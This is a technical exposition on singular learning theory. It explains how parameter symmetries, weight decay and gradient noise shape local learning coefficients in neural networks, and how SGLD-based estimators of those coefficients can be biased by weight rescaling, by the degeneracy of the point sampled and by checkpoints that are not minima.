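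Suppose the frozen matrix is 768 × 768 and the hidden width is 8. The update has 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288 weights, so d/2 is 6,144. The matrix freedom has dimension 64 and the offset is only 32. Aoyagi's formula gives these values:

| Rank of the best update | Lowest LLC | Offset | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,112 | 32 | 0 |
| 7 | 5,732 | 32 | 380 |
| 0 | 3,064 | 32 | 3,048 |

Losing one rank now lowers the LLC by 380, whereas it had no effect in the width-3 network. When the best update is zero, the offset is about 1% of the gap from d/2. The offset depends on the square of the hidden width, while the increase in the LLC from an extra rank depends mostly on the input and output widths. Which effect is larger therefore depends on the shape of the network.

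The lowest LLC can also depend on the data. Ferry and colleagues find that the surrounding network determines which updates change its predictions, through the activations entering the adapted layer and the sensitivity of the output to that layer. If some low-rank updates leave the predictions unchanged, the minimum set gains points. These points may differ in rank from the true update and can determine the lowest LLC. In experiments on multilayer perceptrons and transformers, the degree to which the data constrained the updates varied strongly between layers.

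### What linear networks leave out

In a linear network, the LLC is always half the codimension of the minimum set at the point, so d − 2λ is the number of flat directions on the largest piece through that point. For the zero function, d − 2λ is 18 − 7 = 11 at the most degenerate points. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi describe linear networks as "mildly singular" for this reason. The loss can still rise slowly in directions that aren't flat. At the all-zero weights, the loss has no quadratic part, but the LLC is also 3.5 there.

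For other losses, half the codimension is only an upper bound. *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (Jaudon, 2026) gives the example of the function y² − x³, which is zero along a curve with a cusp at the origin. If a model's error is this function, its loss is (y² − x³)². Away from the cusp, the curve is smooth and the LLC is 1/2, half the codimension. At the cusp, the LLC is 5/12, half of Jaudon's value of 5/6 for the unsquared function. The codimension is still 1 at the cusp, but the curve's two arms run so close together near it that the low-loss region around them shrinks more slowly as the loss threshold falls.

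The overlapping tanh units behave the same way. Their LLC is 5/4, while half the codimension is 3/2. The formula d − 2λ would give 1.5 flat directions, but there is only one. Linear networks cannot have this kind of degeneracy, and Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that anyone extrapolating from linear networks to others must take this into account.

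## Does extra symmetry appear in training for reasons unrelated to the task?

Many weight settings of the width-3 linear network compute the zero function, and their LLCs range from 3.5 to 4.5. They all have the same loss, so the data don't favour any of them. Adding any penalty on the squared weights makes W₁ = W₂ = 0 the only minimum. Weight decay therefore favours the most degenerate of these settings, where the LLC of the unpenalised loss is 3.5.

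Penalties and noisy gradients can do the same in nonlinear networks, and they can also remove units that the task would have used.

### Points that a symmetry does not move

Symmetries that exist at every weight setting leave some settings unchanged. Swapping two hidden units leaves the weights unchanged if the units are identical, and rescaling a ReLU unit leaves them unchanged if its weights are all zero. The first is a case of overlap and the second of elimination, so the network also has a parameter-dependent symmetry at both kinds of point.

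Extra symmetry often gives the weights extra freedom, but not always. In the model f(x) = awx, exchanging a and w preserves the function and leaves points with a = w unchanged. If the target is x, the minimum at a = w = 1 is one of these points, yet its LLC is 1/2, like that of every other minimum on the curve aw = 1. The extra freedom appears at a = w = 0, where either weight can change on its own without affecting the function.

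### Mirror symmetries

*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) treats these cases together as mirror symmetries. A mirror symmetry reverses the sign of some components of the weight vector, in a suitable orthonormal basis, without changing the loss on any example. The mirror is the set of weights where those components are zero. Swapping two units reverses the sign of the difference between their weight vectors, so its mirror is the set of weights where the two units are identical.

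Training can end on a mirror for two reasons. First, the loss is equal at mirror-image points, so on the mirror its slope in the perpendicular direction is zero. A gradient step that starts on the mirror therefore stays on it, whichever examples are in the batch. Second, moving a point to the nearest point of the mirror, at distance s, lowers the sum of squared weights by s². If the move raises the data loss L by Δ, the penalised loss L + γ‖w‖² still falls whenever γ > Δ/s².

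Ziyin applies this to the common symmetries:

- Rescaling favours sparsity. Setting both groups of weights to zero gives a lower penalised loss than any given non-zero values, once γ is large enough.
- Rotation favours low rank, because setting one singular value of the matrix to zero has the same advantage.
- Permutation favours identical units, because replacing two units with two copies of their average has it too.

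The γ that these results require depends on the weights and may be larger than anyone would use. The theorem also states that above some γ every minimum lies on the mirror, but the proof relies on a γ large enough to make the penalised loss convex. A strictly convex loss has only one minimum, which must be its own mirror image. This applies to all the network's mirrors at once, so all the units in a layer are identical at that minimum.

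Units can be identical without being zero. Ziyin gives the example of the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + γ(w₁² + w₂²), whose minima form a line without the γ penalty. For any positive γ, the only minimum is w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + γ).

### The threshold for one unit

The simplest unit has one incoming weight w and one outgoing weight a, and its strength is the product c = aw. Suppose the data loss is ½(c − y)², where y is the strength that the data call for. The penalty on the two weights is

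γ(a² + w²) = γ(|a| − |w|)² + 2γ|c|.

For a given c, the first term is smallest when |a| = |w|, where it is zero. Weight decay on a and w therefore acts on the product as the penalty 2γ|c|, and the unit minimises

½(c − y)² + 2γ|c|.

When y is positive, the slope for c > 0 is c − y + 2γ. If y > 2γ, the slope is zero at c = y − 2γ, which is the minimum. If y ≤ 2γ, the slope is positive for every positive c, so the minimum is at c = 0. Negative y works the same way, so the unit collapses to exactly zero whenever |y| ≤ 2γ.

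If the model instead learns c as a single weight, the penalty is γc² and the solution is y/(1 + 2γ), which is zero only when y is zero. With γ = 0.1 and y = 0.15, the single weight settles at 0.125, while both weights in the two-weight unit go to zero.

Gradient descent can also converge to this zero. Near a = w = 0, the penalised loss has curvature 2γ + |y| in one diagonal direction and 2γ − |y| in the other. If |y| < 2γ, both are positive and gradient descent converges to the origin from nearby weights. If |y| > 2γ, the origin is a saddle point, which gradient descent escapes. When 0 < |y| < 2γ, the origin is a minimum of the penalised loss but a saddle point of the data loss, so the data loss has no LLC there.

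The calculation extends to larger units. Ziyin's rescaling theorem allows negative factors, which ReLU doesn't, but the calculation only needs positive ones. For a ReLU unit whose incoming vector has length r and whose outgoing vector is v, the penalty is at least 2γr‖v‖. For two linear layers, it is at least 2γ times the sum of the singular values of their product. If the loss is ½‖W₂W₁ − B‖², the target B has singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and γ = 0.1, then the network learns singular values 0.8, 0.3 and 0, so W₂W₁ has rank 2 although the target has rank 3.

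Weight decay does not determine how many ReLU units share an incoming direction. Two units with the same incoming direction and positive strengths c₁ and c₂ have a total penalty of 2γ(c₁ + c₂), the same as one unit of strength c₁ + c₂ beside a zeroed unit.

### What minimum weights do to hidden activity

Theiss and colleagues reached the same formula while studying representations. Researchers in neuroscience and machine learning often compare two networks by their similarity matrices, which hold the inner product of the hidden activations for each pair of inputs. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks from many random starting points on XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Gradient descent found six solutions in two families, and the similarity matrices of solutions from different families were nearly uncorrelated.

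They then added an idle unit to a solution from one family, duplicated it and rescaled the copies. This left the function unchanged but made the similarity matrix resemble that of the other family. In wider networks, such changes can produce a larger range of similarity scores, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function.

Choosing the smallest weights removes most of this freedom. For one hidden layer of ReLU units, Theiss and colleagues prove that the smallest sum of squared weights and biases for a given function is twice the sum of the units' strengths r‖v‖, after merging units that share a bend. This holds if the network is wide enough and can reproduce the function without extra units. At that minimum, idle units contribute nothing to the similarity matrix, and each remaining feature is weighted by its strength. An idle unit with large incoming weights is therefore a leftover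 from training that weight decay would remove. The theorem compares weights that compute exactly the same function, but weight decay in training also changes the function.

### Evidence from networks with weight decay

Ziyin trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, using a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 128 and momentum of 0.9. Ziyin then computed the correlation between each pair of units in a fully connected layer of 128 units, over 2,000 test images. With weight decay of 0.001, the units formed blocks with highly correlated activity, which were rare without weight decay. This agrees with the permutation result, but correlated activity is weaker evidence than equal weights, because units that respond to the same one of CIFAR-10's ten classes would also correlate.

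In a second experiment, Ziyin tested rescaling symmetry by adding it where it did not exist, replacing every parameter of a ResNet18 with a product of two parameters. The original and modified networks were both trained with weight decay of 0.0005 and reached about 93% test accuracy. In the modified network, a large share of the parameters ended below one millionth in size, and setting them to zero made no discernible difference to performance.

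In the third experiment, small transformers with one or two single-head attention layers and no feed-forward layers learned linear regression from examples in their input. The ranks of the query and key matrices fell as weight decay rose. The two ranks fell together within a layer, as expected from the matrix freedom between query and key, but ranks in different layers did not track each other.

### Gradient noise

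Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can drive weights to a mirror without any weight decay. Close to the mirror, let s be the distance from it and h the curvature across it of the loss on the current batch. A step with learning rate η multiplies s by 1 − ηh. The batches differ, so h varies from step to step, and s tends to zero if the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative. To second order in η, Ziyin writes this condition as

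η > −2E[h]/E[h²].

This matters when E[h] is negative, so that full-batch gradient descent would move the weights away from the mirror. Suppose h is 4 for half the examples and −5 for the other half, so its average is −0.5. With η = 0.1 and a batch size of one, each step multiplies the distance from the mirror by 0.6 or 1.5 with equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies it by 0.9, so the weights collapse onto the mirror. With η = 0.01, the factors are 0.96 and 1.05, whose product is 1.008, so the weights move away. The threshold is η = 0.05. A batch size of two reduces the variation and raises the threshold to about 0.1.

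The derivation assumes that the other weights change slowly. Ziyin tested its predictions on a linear regression with 200 inputs, one example per step and no weight decay. The ordinary model did not reach a sparse solution at any learning rate. When each coefficient was a product of two weights, higher learning rates gave sparser solutions. Ziyin also trained a product of two 200 × 200 matrices on noisy data, and its rank fell as the gradient noise grew. The model stayed at full rank when the identity was added to each matrix, which removes the rotation symmetry.

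### Training close to a mirror

Weights that start off a mirror may approach it without ever reaching it. In *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025) prove that a network's symmetries create structural invariant manifolds. These are sets of weights that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, cannot leave, whatever the data or loss function. In a fully connected network, each such set smaller than the whole weight space contains weights at which some units are identical, and the network there acts like a narrower one. Researchers have observed that units tend to align during training, and they call this neuron condensation.

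For two units with exponential activation, f(x) = a₁e^(w₁x) + a₂e^(w₂x), the proof shows that the only invariant sets are the whole weight space, the plane where the units are identical, and everything outside that plane. Because the third set is invariant, two distinct units never become exactly identical in finite time, though they can get closer. The closer they are, the longer the network behaves approximately like a one-unit network. Condensation in a trained network is therefore usually approximate.

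These theorems cover smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. They also don't determine which set a given run approaches. The data, the loss and the starting weights affect which one it is.

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, conjecture that training consists mainly of jumps between more and less symmetric states. They trained a network to imitate another network, starting from such small weights that all units were almost identical. They recorded a broken symmetry each time a pair of units moved apart beyond a threshold, and these breaks coincided with periods when the loss fell quickly. The symmetry at the start came from the initialisation, and the network lost it as it learned the task. This doesn't establish that the breaks caused the loss to fall, because a network that needs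 more distinct units must both separate them and improve its fit.

### Removing the pull toward symmetric points

An experiment that removes the pull toward the symmetric points while keeping the data and the penalty gives stronger causal evidence. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) adds a small fixed random vector θ₀ to the weights before computing the loss, so that training minimises L(θ + θ₀) + γ‖θ‖². This moves the network's symmetric points slightly away from the point that weight decay favours. In the two-weight unit, the symmetric point with zero strength is now at a = −a₀ and w = −w₀. At that point the penalty pulls both weights toward zero with a force proportional to γ and θ₀, so the unit cannot stay there.

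Adding θ₀ only shifts the data loss in parameter space, so the loss keeps its always-present symmetries and its LLCs. Any difference in the trained network's LLC would come from training ending at a different point.

Four-layer networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had low-rank activations in the first layer under ordinary weight decay. Accuracy was much worse when weight decay was strong or the inputs were scaled down. The random shift made the networks more robust to both changes. In ordinary ResNet18 training on CIFAR-10, small shifts made no significant difference to accuracy, so collapse was probably not limiting performance there.

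A ResNet18 trained on unlabelled CIFAR-100 images (self-supervised training) had an output layer in which 70% of the eigenvalues of the activations were almost zero. A linear classifier reached 22.2% accuracy on that layer and 46.8% on the layer before it. With the shift, the share of near-zero eigenvalues fell to 0%, and accuracy on the output layer rose to between 30.7% and 32.5%. Symmetry therefore explains at most part of the gap between the layers.

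### Learning rate, batch size and momentum in ResNet18

Lau and colleagues also varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time in their ResNet18 runs. LLC estimates were lower with higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum. As in the weight decay runs, the offset cannot explain this trend, so it must come from the remainder or from errors in the estimates.

Gradient noise should have an effect in the same direction. A higher learning rate makes the collapse condition easier to meet, and smaller batches increase E[h²], which lowers the threshold. Momentum of 0.9 makes each gradient move the weights about ten times as far in total, so it acts much like a higher learning rate.

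Lau and colleagues did not count identical or zeroed units, however, so their runs don't test this explanation. Ziyin's ResNet18 results count somewhat against it. Without weight decay, blocks of correlated units were rare even with a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9. Noise at those settings was apparently not enough to merge many units in the layer Ziyin examined. It could still have affected other layers, or the optimiser could have lowered the LLC by finding directions where the loss rises slowly without any units having collapsed.

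### How much of a collapse comes from the data?

In the threshold |y| ≤ 2γ, y comes from the data and γ from the optimiser. Suppose a network has five independent two-weight units, and the strengths that best fit the data are 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The table shows the strengths the units reach under three levels of weight decay.

| γ | Threshold 2γ | Learned strengths | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|
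| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98, 0.48, 0.18, 0.08, 0.03 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.92, 0.42, 0.12, 0.02, 0 | 4 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70, 0.20, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |

The data determine the order in which the units vanish, with the weakest vanishing first, and γ determines how many vanish. The number of zeroed units can therefore differ between networks trained on the same data with different γ, or on different data with the same γ. The scaled MNIST inputs are an example of the second case, because scaling weakened the signal but left the digit classes unchanged. If y is exactly zero, the unit collapses at every positive γ, so its disappearance does reflect the task.

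The learning rate above which gradient noise collapses a unit depends on the label noise as well as the function to be learned. Consider the model awx with standard normal inputs and targets y = βx plus random label noise of standard deviation σ. Near a = w = 0, the curvature h along a = w is −xy for each example, so E[h] = −β and E[h²] = 3β² + σ². Without weight decay, the unit collapses once the learning rate η exceeds about 2β/(3β² + σ²). For β = 0.1, this threshold is about 0.2 when σ = 1 and about 0.02 when σ = 3, although the best function is 0.1x in both cases.

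A collapse can also persist after the data that produced it is replaced. Ziyin trained a linear regression on ten datasets in turn, with each coefficient written as a product of two weights. Each dataset had 100 new points from the same distribution, so the relation to be learned never changed. The number of parameters with vanishing gradients rose steadily from one dataset to the next. That number stayed low in ordinary regression, which has no rescaling symmetry. Adding weak random noise to the gradients kept it equally low in the product version, because the noise pushes weights off the mirror.

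## Do measured learning coefficients respect these symmetries?

Nobody can calculate the exact LLC of ResNet18 or a language model, so researchers estimate it from the losses of weights sampled near the trained network. The estimates share the exact LLC's invariance under rescaling and the cancellation of the offset only if the sampling respects the same symmetries.

### The estimator

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC at a trained point w\* as

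λ̂ = nβ(average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w\*),

where n is the number of data points and β = 1/log n. For a million data points, nβ is about 72,400. They sample each weight setting w with a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²).

The first term favours weights with low loss. The second is a Gaussian pull towards the trained point, and γ sets its strength.

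We can see why this gives λ by leaving out the pull and assuming the multiplicity is 1. Differentiating the volume law V(ε) ≈ cε^λ shows that the volume of weight space per unit of excess loss is roughly proportional to ε^(λ−1). The sampling density multiplies this by exp(−nβε), so the average excess loss is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ.

The pull keeps the samples near w\*, because without it they could move to a different minimum. The pull replaces the small ball in the definition of the LLC. Lau and colleagues conjecture that this replacement does not change the coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but they leave the proof and the exact conditions to future work.

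They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at w\* and repeats the step

w ← w + (τ/2)[γ(w\* − w) − nβg] + √τ ξ.

Here g is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, ξ is a vector of independent standard normal noise, and τ is the step size. The gradient moves the weights towards lower loss, the pull moves them back towards w\*, and the noise spreads them out.

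### Why the pull depends on scale

Suppose the loss rises as ½hx² at distance x from w\* in some direction. A perfect sampler then gets a contribution to λ̂ from this direction of

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ).

A direction's contribution to the measured learning coefficient is close to ½ if nβh is much larger than γ, and zero if the direction is flat. Rescaling a unit changes h, so it can change the contribution.

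Consider again the active ReLU unit with 10 incoming and 5 outgoing weights, which adds 7 to the LLC. Let its incoming vector have length r and its outgoing vector length 1/r, so that the unit computes the same function for every r. Suppose also that any small change δ in that function raises the loss by δ². The curvatures are then:

- 2/r² in the nine directions that turn the incoming vector,
- 2r² in the four directions that turn the outgoing vector,
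- 2(r² + 1/r²) in the direction that changes the unit's strength,
- zero along the orbit.

With lengths (1, 1), every direction except the flat one has a curvature of 2 or 4. With lengths (100, 0.01), the nine incoming directions have a curvature of 0.0002, and the other five have a curvature of 20,000. The table gives the estimate from a perfect sampler with a million data points.

| Strength of the pull, γ | Lengths (1, 1) | Lengths (100, 0.01) |
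|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 6.71 |
| 10 | 7.00 | 5.16 |
| 100 | 7.00 | 3.07 |

The LLC is 7 in every case. Lau and colleagues recommend values of γ between 1 and 10 when sampling becomes unstable, but they used 100 for a small language model and for a network trained on MNIST.

### Why equal steps depend on scale

SGLD uses the same step size τ for every weight. In a direction with total curvature K = nβh + γ, each step multiplies the distance from w\* by 1 − τK/2 before adding noise. The sampler diverges if τ is above 4/K, and it needs roughly 2/(τK) steps to reach its equilibrium spread. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, and the shallowest determines how long the sampler must run.

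The limit on τ is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ for the unit with lengths (1, 1) and about 2.8 × 10⁻⁹, or 5,000 times smaller, for the same unit with lengths (100, 0.01). Setting τ to 1% of the limit keeps the error from the finite step size to about 1%. With γ = 1, the sampler then needs about 100 steps to explore the non-flat directions of the balanced unit and about 4.7 billion for the unbalanced one.

After 50,000 steps, the estimate is about 7.0 for the balanced unit and 2.5 for the unbalanced one. The unbalanced unit's estimate is lower because the sampler has barely moved in its nine shallow directions. A unit whose outgoing weights are zero also adds 2.5 to the LLC, so an active unit can produce the same estimate as an idle one purely because of how its weights are scaled.

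Using the balanced unit's step size for both units would be worse. That step size is 50 times the unbalanced unit's limit, so each step would at first multiply the unbalanced unit's distance from w\* in the steep directions by about 99.

Real comparisons often use one step size for many networks. In their ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues chose the sampler's settings once for each set of runs and applied them to every checkpoint, which doesn't make the estimates equally accurate at every point. They removed the few runs that diverged or gave negative estimates. Weight decay brings the lengths of a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors closer together, so networks trained with different amounts of weight decay can differ in how balanced these lengths are as well as in their LLCs.

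### The rescaling tests

Adjusting each weight's step size separately corrects the second problem. If rescaling multiplies a weight by c, its gradient is divided by c, but the weight has to move c times as far to have the same effect. Multiplying its step size by c² produces this larger move and also scales the noise by c. Using different step sizes for different weights or combinations of weights is called preconditioning.

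Furman and Lau tested preconditioned SGLD on small ReLU networks of several sizes. They divided the weights and biases of one layer by a factor α and multiplied the next layer's weights by α. As α varied over eight orders of magnitude, the learning coefficient estimates stayed the same within statistical error. Lau and colleagues report the same experiment, in which they computed the losses on the full dataset instead of on small batches.

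The result depends on step sizes that both papers set by hand, using the known value of α, because the original sampler would have needed prohibitively small steps. In a trained network nobody knows how far each unit is from balance, so the sampler would have to learn the step sizes as it runs. The step-size factors printed in both papers are the inverse of the c² rule, probably by mistake, since they would make the mismatch worse.

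Preconditioning doesn't correct the Gaussian pull, which still acts on the rescaled weights. A range of eight orders of magnitude must include scaling up or down by a factor of at least 10,000. With a million data points and γ = 1, a perfect sampler would then give an estimate of 2.5 for the unit above if its incoming weights had grown, or 5 if its outgoing weights had. The flat result therefore suggests that the test used a much weaker pull or rescaled the pull with the weights. Neither paper gives the value of γ for this test.

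Lau and colleagues write that they have not tested invariance in general. Their test uses one scaling factor shared by a whole layer, so it doesn't cover separate scalings of individual units or the matrix transformations that leave an attention head's output unchanged. Rotations shouldn't affect estimates from plain SGLD, because its Gaussian pull and random steps are equally strong in every direction.

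Furman and Lau also compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, an older method that uses the whole dataset at each step and rejects some moves to correct numerical errors. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two methods gave nearly identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points. This is good evidence that SGLD's small batches caused little error there. The comparison doesn't test for rescaling errors, since both methods used the same step size for every weight.

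### Samplers that set their own step sizes

RMSPropSGLD gives each weight its own step size, roughly τ divided by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. AdamSGLD does the same and also averages the gradients over recent steps. Multiplying a weight by c divides its gradients by c, so these methods multiply its step size by c, but fully correcting for the rescaling requires multiplying the step size by c².

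For the unit with lengths (100, 0.01), the curvature from the loss is 100 million times higher in the steep directions than in the shallow ones. RMSProp scaling reduces the effective ratio to about 10,000, and the c² rule would reduce it to 1. The adaptive samplers therefore reduce the dependence on scale but introduce a dependence on the choice of axes. Rotating the coordinates of an attention head mixes its weights and changes their individual gradients, so the sampler takes different steps.

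| Symmetry | Gaussian pull | Equal steps (SGLD) | RMSProp steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering units, flipping signs | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Rotation | Unaffected | Unaffected | Affected |
| Rescaling | Affected | Affected | Partly corrected |

### The benchmark on linear networks

Lau and colleagues found that their estimates for linear networks of up to 100 million weights agreed well with the lowest LLC in the minimum set, but the LLC at the point they sampled could have been higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland later tested the accuracy of samplers on deep linear networks at points they had constructed so that they could calculate the LLC at each one.

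The 2026 version of their benchmark compares five samplers: SGLD, RMSPropSGLD, AdamSGLD, and two methods with momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT. SGHMC uses fixed friction to slow the weights, and SGNHT adjusts the friction as it runs. Each estimate used a million data points, batches of 500, γ = 1 and the last 10% of a single 50,000-step run.

They measured the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, which is positive when the estimate λ̂ is below the true LLC λ. They also measured the order preservation rate, the share of pairs of networks whose estimates come in the same order as their true LLCs.

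The large tests covered four sizes, from about 100,000 to about 100 million weights, and used only the most degenerate points. At about 10 million weights, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size. However, at the step sizes where SGLD's average error was small, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between runs. Their advantage was smaller at 100 million weights and less clear at 100,000.

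The two adaptive samplers also preserved order over a wider range of step sizes in the larger networks, including at step sizes too small to give accurate values. That supports the common practice of trusting the order of estimates more than their size. The pairs were fairly easy to order, though, because the networks differed in width, depth and rank. By Aoyagi's formula, the true LLCs in the 10-million-weight class can range from about 66,000 to 1.9 million. The LLCs of two checkpoints of one network are usually much closer together.

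Hitchcock and Hoogland's results are empirical. Standard proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient doesn't grow too quickly with distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this assumption fails for linear networks with two or more layers.

### Errors that depend on the point

To compare more and less degenerate points, Hitchcock and Hoogland used smaller networks, with up to about 10,000 weights. Calculating the LLC at an arbitrary minimum requires solving a series of optimisation problems, which is infeasible for larger networks. For each sampler and each kind of point, they chose the step size with the best average accuracy. The best step size was the same for both kinds of point in every sampler except SGHMC.

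| Sampler | Most degenerate points | Randomly produced, usually less degenerate points |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Underestimates | Accurate |
| RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD | Little or no overestimation | Overestimate systematically |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | Similar accuracy, more scatter | Similar accuracy, less scatter |

All five samplers' estimates varied more at the most degenerate points. For SGLD, raising the step size there mostly caused more runs to fail, without much improvement in accuracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for why the adaptive samplers overestimated the coefficient. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall in these small networks, but the adaptive samplers did better than them at the most degenerate points of larger networks. Nobody knows whether the same happens at less degenerate points.

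Hitchcock and Hoogland call the randomly produced minima "generic parameters", which can be misleading because they also use "generic" for always-present symmetries. They give each layer a random rank and apply random changes of basis, so the layers usually lack full rank and the minima usually have parameter-dependent symmetries as well. These minima are also not typical results of training.

The random changes of basis are also a weak test of the effect of scale, because they keep every non-zero singular value of each weight matrix between about 0.37 and 2.7. None of the points is nearly as unbalanced as a unit with lengths (100, 0.01).

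### What happens to a difference

An estimate is the true LLC plus an error, so a difference between two estimates is

λ̂₁ − λ̂₂ = (λ₁ − λ₂) + (error₁ − error₂).

Even when the offset cancels in the first bracket, the errors cancel only if they are equal. The benchmark shows that they can depend on how degenerate the point is.

In the width-3 linear network, the zero function has minima with LLCs of 3.5 and 4.5. If SGLD underestimates the first by 10% and gets the second right, the estimates are 3.15 and 4.5, a difference of 1.35 instead of 1. If an adaptive sampler gets the first right and overestimates the second by 10%, the estimates are 3.5 and 4.95, a difference of 1.45. The 10% is illustrative, but the direction of each error matches the benchmark, so both kinds of sampler would tend to exaggerate the gap between more and less degenerate points.

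Small percentage errors also matter more in large networks. A two-layer linear network of width 2,000 with a target of rank 500 has a lowest LLC of 1,718,750, and raising the rank by one adds 375. If the relative error differs by one percentage point between two checkpoints, the measured difference shifts by about 17,000, as much as a change of 46 ranks. A relative error that is the same at both checkpoints would be harmless, because it would change the measured difference by only that percentage.

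Comparing results from several samplers and step sizes can reveal some of these errors. Hitchcock and Hoogland did this for an attention head in a four-layer transformer, where the true LLC is unknown. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent LLC curves over training across a range of step sizes, while SGLD did not. RMSPropSGLD also failed visibly when the step size was too large, whereas SGLD could return plausible but wrong values. Consistency alone doesn't rule out bias, since RMSPropSGLD's estimates were systematically too high at the less degenerate points of the small linear networks.

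### Checkpoints that are not minima

The LLC is defined at a local minimum, but researchers often estimate it at checkpoints in the middle of training. The loss there still slopes downward in some direction, so the samples can reach weights with lower loss than the checkpoint. This lowers the estimate and can make it negative.

The effect can be large even for a gentle slope. Suppose the loss falls by 0.0001 per unit of distance in one direction and has no curvature there. With a million data points and γ = 1, the samples settle on average about 7.2 units downhill, which lowers the estimate by 52. Raising γ to 100 reduces the drop to about 0.5 but also lowers the estimate for the unbalanced ReLU unit from 6.71 to 3.07, so no single value of γ removes both errors.

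The slope could also affect Lau and colleagues' weight decay comparison with ResNet18, because the trained weights were not at minima of the loss they measured. For weights of a given size, stronger weight decay makes the slope steeper, which would lower the estimates more. Part of the trend they report could therefore come from the estimator.

Furman and Lau avoid the problem in one experiment by replacing the training labels with the network's own outputs at each checkpoint. Each checkpoint then fits its labels perfectly, so it is a global minimum of the new loss. Replacing the labels does not change the always-present symmetries. The estimate describes the function the network computes at that checkpoint, not the network's progress on the task.

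They used this method to follow linear networks with five inputs and five outputs, trained from small random weights. Such networks learn in stages, adding one rank at a time, and the estimates rose as the training loss fell from one stage to the next. These rises agree with the changes in rank, but each estimate used only 100 sampling steps, compared with 10,000 to 50,000 in their accuracy tests. Sampling runs this short may not have levelled off, which would make the estimates too low.

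## Which kind of symmetry can be mistaken for learned structure?

Researchers who track the LLC during training often infer from a change in the estimate that the network's internal structure changed. This inference is sound only if the exact LLC also changed, the change came from the remainder ρ rather than the offset, and the remainder changed because of something the network learned. Always-present symmetries can distort the estimate or add different offsets to the two sides of a comparison. Parameter-dependent symmetries can change the remainder for reasons unrelated to learning.

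### False differences from always-present symmetries

Symmetries that are always present add the same offset to the exact LLCs of two checkpoints of one network, so they do not affect the difference between the two LLCs. The exception is at points with unusually small orbits, where the offset can differ.

Offsets can produce a false difference when the components being compared have different shapes, and dividing by the number of weights doesn't remove it. In GPT-2 small, an attention head would still look about 4% simpler per weight than a feed-forward layer of GELU units, even if neither had any redundancy beyond the symmetries it always has.

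Estimates can differ even within one network, because training can move the weights along an orbit. For a ReLU unit with incoming vector u and outgoing vector v, the loss has zero slope along the orbit, so gradient flow keeps ‖u‖² − ‖v‖² constant. With a weight decay penalty γ‖w‖², this difference decays as e^(−4γt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps.

Suppose a unit with 10 incoming and 5 outgoing weights starts with lengths 10 and 0.1, and the data hold its strength at 1. With γ = 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.005, the lengths become about 1.2 and 0.85 after 500,000 steps. The unit adds 7 to the exact LLC throughout, but with a million data points and a pull of strength 100, a perfect sampler's estimate of this contribution rises from 6.71 to 6.99. In a layer of 1,000 such units, the total estimate would rise by about 285 even though the function doesn't change.

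### What changes when a symmetry appears

Researchers disagree about how much flat directions can reveal about a network. Some consider conserved quantities such as ‖u‖² − ‖v‖² uninformative because they only give the network's position on its orbit, where every point computes the same function. They expect the same of the conserved quantities of parameter-dependent symmetries. Others reply that parameter-dependent symmetries appear and disappear during training, for example when a unit stops responding to any input.

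These views are compatible. The LLC depends on the number of flat directions, which is constant for always-present symmetries but can change for parameter-dependent ones. It does not depend on the position along a flat direction, which is uninformative for both kinds of symmetry.

The argument for interpreting LLC changes as structural starts from this difference. In a fixed architecture, the LLC can change only through the remainder, which can change when parameter-dependent symmetries form or break, among other ways.

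The LLC can track structure in a layer of 20 ReLU units with biases, one input and one output. The layer's function consists of straight pieces joined at bends, and each active unit supplies one bend. An active unit adds 1 to the LLC, half for the bend's position and half for its sharpness. A spare unit with zero outgoing weight adds 1/2. If the target has b bends and the other units are spare, the LLC is 10 + b/2, so each extra bend raises it by 1/2.

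The LLC depends on how the network stores its spare units. Two overlapping units have a lower LLC than one active and one spare unit, although both pairs produce one bend.

### Skalse's criticism

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that nothing in the theory makes a low learning coefficient correspond to a simple function. The example was a model with 15 parameters that outputs fourth-degree polynomials. One of the polynomial's coefficients is a single parameter, and the others are products of two, three, four and five parameters. Skalse argued that a complicated polynomial could have a lower learning coefficient than a simple one, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged.

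Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who helped develop the refined LLC, replied that it wasn't clear which polynomial in the example had the lower LLC. They all have the same LLC if the data contain at least five different inputs. The loss then behaves like a sum of five terms, (p_i − c_i)², where p_i is the product of parameters for one coefficient and c_i is its target. The terms share no parameters, so their LLCs add. Each contributes 1/2 whether or not c_i is zero, so every polynomial has an LLC of 5/2.

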